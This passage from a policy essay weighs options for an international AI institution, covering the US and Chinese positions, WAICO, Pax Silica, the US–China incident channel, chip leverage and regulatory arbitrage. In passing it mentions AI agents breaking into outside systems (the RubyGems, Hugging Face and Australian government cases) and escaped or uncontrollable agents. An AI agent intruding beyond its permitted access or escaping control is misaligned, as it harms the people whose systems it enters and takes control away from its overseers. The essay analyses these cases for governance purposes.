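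*The New Sovereignty* (1995), by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, takes the opposite view. It argues that states usually break agreements because the text is unclear or they lack the money and staff to comply. Sanctions are expensive and governments rarely use them, so regular reporting, technical help and the wish to remain in good standing do more to keep members in line. The ozone treaty has since provided an example. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply without any penalty under the treaty.

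Reputation has had some effect on AI companies too. Five days after the researchers published their account of RubyGems, OpenAI revealed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster. Anthropic searched its records and disclosed its three break-ins after seeing what had happened to OpenAI. But this pressure works only once an incident is public. Hugging Face had already disclosed its intrusion when OpenAI came forward, and outsiders exposed the RubyGems and DseWiki cases. The Australian government had no outsider to warn it and waited months to find out.

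The Chayeses' argument also relies on punishment more than it first appears to. China's factories feared the Chinese police rather than the ozone secretariat, and South Africa reformed its laws because investors were watching the grey list. In each regime, reporting revealed the problem and someone outside the international body could penalise those responsible. An AI agency could work the same way without sanctions of its own. National law would have to punish developers for hiding an incident, and the agency would need the right to receive incident reports and pass them to every country affected.

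The penalty for hiding an incident should be much larger than the penalty for having one, or companies will do better by staying silent. According to act legal, reporting an incident under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is a sensible start. The Act's channels for outsiders are less helpful. Help Net Security explains that employees can anonymously report a developer to the AI Office, and companies that build products on the developer's model can complain if the developer breaches its safety duties. The general complaints tool excludes those duties, so a business attacked by an AI agent can't use it to complain about them.

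## Can an institution work without the United States and China?

The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the Scientific Panel's count of the largest AI clusters, and the United States alone has 75%. An institution without them could still gather evidence, test open-weight models and set conditions for products sold in its members' markets. But it could not limit the training of frontier models, because nearly all of that training takes place in the United States and China, which would not be bound by its rules.

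### The American position

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Donald Trump as likewise opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and rules that would "destroy the tremendous potential of this technology". Vice-President JD Vance had argued at the Paris summit in February 2025 that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and that large companies that ask for safety rules may really want protection from smaller competitors. The United States also has three-quarters of the computing power, so it has the most to lose from a body in which other countries can outvote it.

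Trump accepts some oversight of AI companies when Americans carry it out. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Since an executive order that month, his administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean all AI, not only future systems that outperform people. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump planned to name someone to oversee it.

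The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. But its promise of an external auditor is firmer than the Paris Call's support for independent evaluation "where appropriate", and its signatories include Google, Meta and xAI, which did not join the Paris Call. Other countries have no right under the accord to see what the auditors find, which is its main gap for them.

American officials have also kept working with foreign governments on technical questions. The United States still belongs to the Network, and it is willing to start international groups when it can choose the members. It launched one, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the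 Chinese government (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The signatories don't name China, but they want to keep these technologies away from "hostile actors". One of their five proposed working groups covers AI security and resilience, so Pax Silica could take up frontier risk. For now, though, it is meant to protect the members' technology from outsiders, and it does not restrain the members' own developers.

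The American position could change. VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But even a sympathetic president would struggle to join a treaty, because ratification needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. An institution would be more likely to gain American participation if it started with an agreement that the president can accept alone.

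### The Chinese position

Chinese officials say the UN should have the main role in governing AI globally. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether talks with the United States would be enough, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China stands for "upholding the UN's role as the main channel" and would also keep talking to the Americans (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Mao Ning, also of the foreign ministry, objected to "exclusive groupings" in response to the Pax Silica declaration. Foreign minister Wang Yi wants China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026).

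The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. Most of the plan's 13 points concern infrastructure, data, open-source software, technical standards and help for developing countries. On safety, it recommends risk assessment, testing and sharing information about threats. It also supports the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. The plan is not binding and contains no capability thresholds.

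China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. Arab48, an Arabic news site, adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. The signing is its last well-documented step, and the number of ratifications will be a better measure of its strength than the number of signatures.

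WAICO's mandate is to promote cooperation and global governance and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's report of the agreement mentions no inspections, model tests or penalties. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Chinese president Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars the day after the signing. For a government without a frontier developer, these places may be more valuable than taking part in a discussion of safety thresholds.

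China risks little by supporting the UN, since the General Assembly can't bind it and it has a veto in the Security Council. Its support is still meaningful, because Chinese developers already have to submit public chatbots for assessment at home, so a global duty to test models before release would require less change from them than from American developers. Whether China let outsiders examine an unreleased Chinese model would be a better test of its intentions.

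The United States and China resemble each other on security exceptions more than they admit. Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should not stretch the idea of national security in AI, a complaint that fits American export controls. But Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that China has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and are capable of hacking.

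### What have they agreed with each other?

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said at the time that he wanted a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Officials held a first session in September during trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese commerce ministry (cited in Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the American government announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

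According to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next round in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House gave a similar description but called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. Bessent has been more specific. He suggested that the talks could cover responses to uncontrollable AI agents and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he said in a November speech that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

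It is unclear whether the November round took place. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, but by early December neither appears to have announced that it had happened. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

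Bessent later said that the leaders had also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in all military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The promise is therefore weaker than most of the declarations that critics call toothless.

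The incident channel is more promising because it requires little trust. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick explanation could stop them from retaliating. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. Stephen Wu, an investor, asks how the text defines an incident and who will be at each end of the line. The second question matters. When the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined.

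The dialogue is also attached to the trade negotiations, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in charge. This means senior officials meet regularly, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the dialogue. In mid-November, days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The dispute nearly interrupted the dialogue, but the leaders still met.

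### Two countries, a club or everyone?

The United States and China could start with a bilateral deal, which would cover about 90% of the computing power in the Panel's count. The best precedent is from 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. More than 100 other countries later joined the treaty. The incident channel could similarly lead to a shared test for biological weapons risk, and then to an agreement that other countries could sign.

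The main weakness is that each side would have to take the other's word. In September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their own companies, and they set up a hotline for disputes. The security company FireEye recorded fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, although the decline had begun in 2014. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, and no neutral body had the authority to decide who was right. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

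A bilateral limit on training would also soon need other countries to join. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips. If 10% of them are outside the United States and China, that is about two million chips, roughly 70 times the number needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

A small group of willing states can act without waiting for reluctant ones. In 1997, governments frustrated with UN disarmament talks agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines. The United States, China and Russia stayed out, but more than 160 countries joined, and members have destroyed over 50 million mines.

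The landmine ban worked because its members gave up their own weapons. The countries whose leaders signed the Call for Control have few frontier models to give up, so a club of these countries would mostly make rules for foreign companies. Clubs can also lose members when an outside rival looks dangerous. Finland, a sponsor of the Call, left the landmine treaty in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia.

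Only a body open to every country would include the places where a developer that breaks the rules might move and where an escaped AI agent might do damage. The United States and China would also each find it harder to dismiss such a body as a tool of the other.

The United States and China could stay out of an AI institution or obey only the rules that suit them. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created an authority to control mining of the deep seabed. The United States objected, and governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994 to meet its concerns, but the Senate has never approved the Convention. American governments treat most of its other rules as binding customary law. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters, outside the authority's system. The United States would probably treat an AI agency similarly.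 It might well follow a universal rule on warning other countries of incidents, which would also protect American banks and hospitals, but refuse a limit on training.

Whether to wait for the United States and China depends on the rule. A limit on training compute makes little sense until both agree to it, but a club of countries can start immediately on shared tests and conditions for access to its own markets.

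### What do the other countries control?

Middle powers (countries with some international influence but less than the United States or China) have only 10% of computing power, but their markets and their control of parts of the chip supply chain give them additional leverage over AI. The Dutch company ASML makes chip-printing machines, South Korea has memory-chip factories, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in chip production.

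The Dutch government wants to decide for itself how to use this position. According to the Egyptian site El Balad, its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said on a visit to Beijing that export controls were his country's own decision, and he opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on selling chip-making equipment to China. He and Wang also issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI. The Netherlands signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, so it has both the motive and the means to press for international rules.

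The Netherlands has limited freedom to use ASML as leverage. The company's most advanced machines depend on American technology, including a light source made in San Diego, so the American government can restrict their sale too. Controlling the machines is also a clumsy way to influence American AI companies. The Dutch could stop ASML from servicing its machines in Taiwan, but that would disrupt the supply of chips for phones and cars as well as AI.

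Chip restrictions also become less effective as the target country adapts. According to Gulf News, the latest American restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, but Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If China can eventually make enough good chips at home, export restrictions will give the United States and the Netherlands little leverage.

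Countries that host data centres also have influence, because they can require operators to identify their customers and declare large training runs. American companies build data centres abroad for the land and electricity, and Chinese companies were renting American chips in third countries' data centres until the new rule. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both signed the Call, could impose these requirements without permission from Washington or Beijing, although the Americans could respond by sending the chips elsewhere.

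Governments have the least control over talent. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated in its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* that 42% of top AI researchers worked in the United States in 2022 and 28% in China, which leaves 30% in other countries. Those countries can fund safety laboratories and attract researchers home, but a democracy can't stop a researcher from taking a job in the United States.

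### Would strict rules just move development elsewhere?

Most frontier development already takes place in the United States and China. If a club of other countries made strict rules, American and Chinese developers could go on training at home. The rules would first burden smaller companies inside the club, such as Mistral AI and Cohere, and some of them might leave.

Rules in a large market can still change what foreign companies do. After the EU required a common charging port for phones, Apple put it on new iPhones everywhere because making two versions wasn't worthwhile. Software is easier to divide by country. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some of its new models in the EU because of uncertainty about the rules there. Whether a club's rule spreads will therefore depend on what it regulates. A company can easily switch off a feature for European users, but frontier training runs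 are so expensive that it would struggle to train one model with safety checks for Europe and another without them for everyone else. Rules on training are therefore more likely to change what the company does everywhere, if it wants the club's customers enough to comply at all.

### Rival bodies and weak rules

Governments that want AI rules now have several groups to choose from.

| Group | Governments | Is the United States in it? | Is China in it? | Main subject |
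|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | 9 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Methods for testing models |
| WAICO | 29 founding signatories (July 2026) | No | Yes | Cooperation, with an emphasis on developing countries |
| Call for Control | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission (21 September 2026) | No | No | A request for a new institution |
| Pax Silica declaration | 10 signatories (15 November 2026) | Yes | No | Protection of technology and infrastructure |
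| US–China dialogue | 2 | Yes | Yes | Risks, benefits and incidents |

A government or company could avoid strict rules by choosing among institutions, much as shipowners choose among countries. An owner can register a vessel almost anywhere, and many pick a country with low taxes and light regulation. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, though few of the owners live there. If WAICO approved a model after an easy test and a Western club demanded a hard one, a developer would prefer the easy test, and a government short of money might accept its result.

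That danger is still distant, because none of these groups has binding safety rules for frontier models that a developer could escape. The groups also still overlap. Kazakhstan signed both the Call for Control and the WAICO agreement, while Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the Call and the Pax Silica declaration. Guterres attended the WAICO signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, so he evidently does not see it as a threat to the UN.

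Port inspections make a lenient shipping registry less of an advantage. Since 1982 European maritime authorities have coordinated inspections of foreign ships in their ports, and inspectors can detain a dangerous ship whichever country registered it. Countries that buy AI services could likewise agree on a minimum test and apply it to every model on their markets, whichever organisation had already approved it.

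### The case against any central body

Some opponents would reject a global AI agency even if the United States and China both joined, partly because a slow approval process could delay new medicines and materials as well as dangerous models. The people who would have benefited rarely know what they have lost. Officials would therefore have a reason to be too cautious, since the public would blame them for a disaster they allowed but not for a cure that arrived five years late. This argument is strong against licensing every model, but much weaker against testing a few of the most capable ones for several weeks before release.

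The other argument is that an agency with the power to decide who may build advanced AI would give that power to any government or company that gained control of it. Authoritarian governments would have seats on its board. Large developers could shape rules that only they can afford to follow, as Vance warned. A single world laboratory such as MAGIC would be the most dangerous form of such an agency.

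Power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies in two countries, and doing nothing would not spread it out. An international agency could reduce that concentration by making the companies answer to more people, but would increase it by taking over their work. A duty to warn another country that an AI agent has entered its computers carries almost none of these dangers, because it delays no product and gives nobody control of a model.
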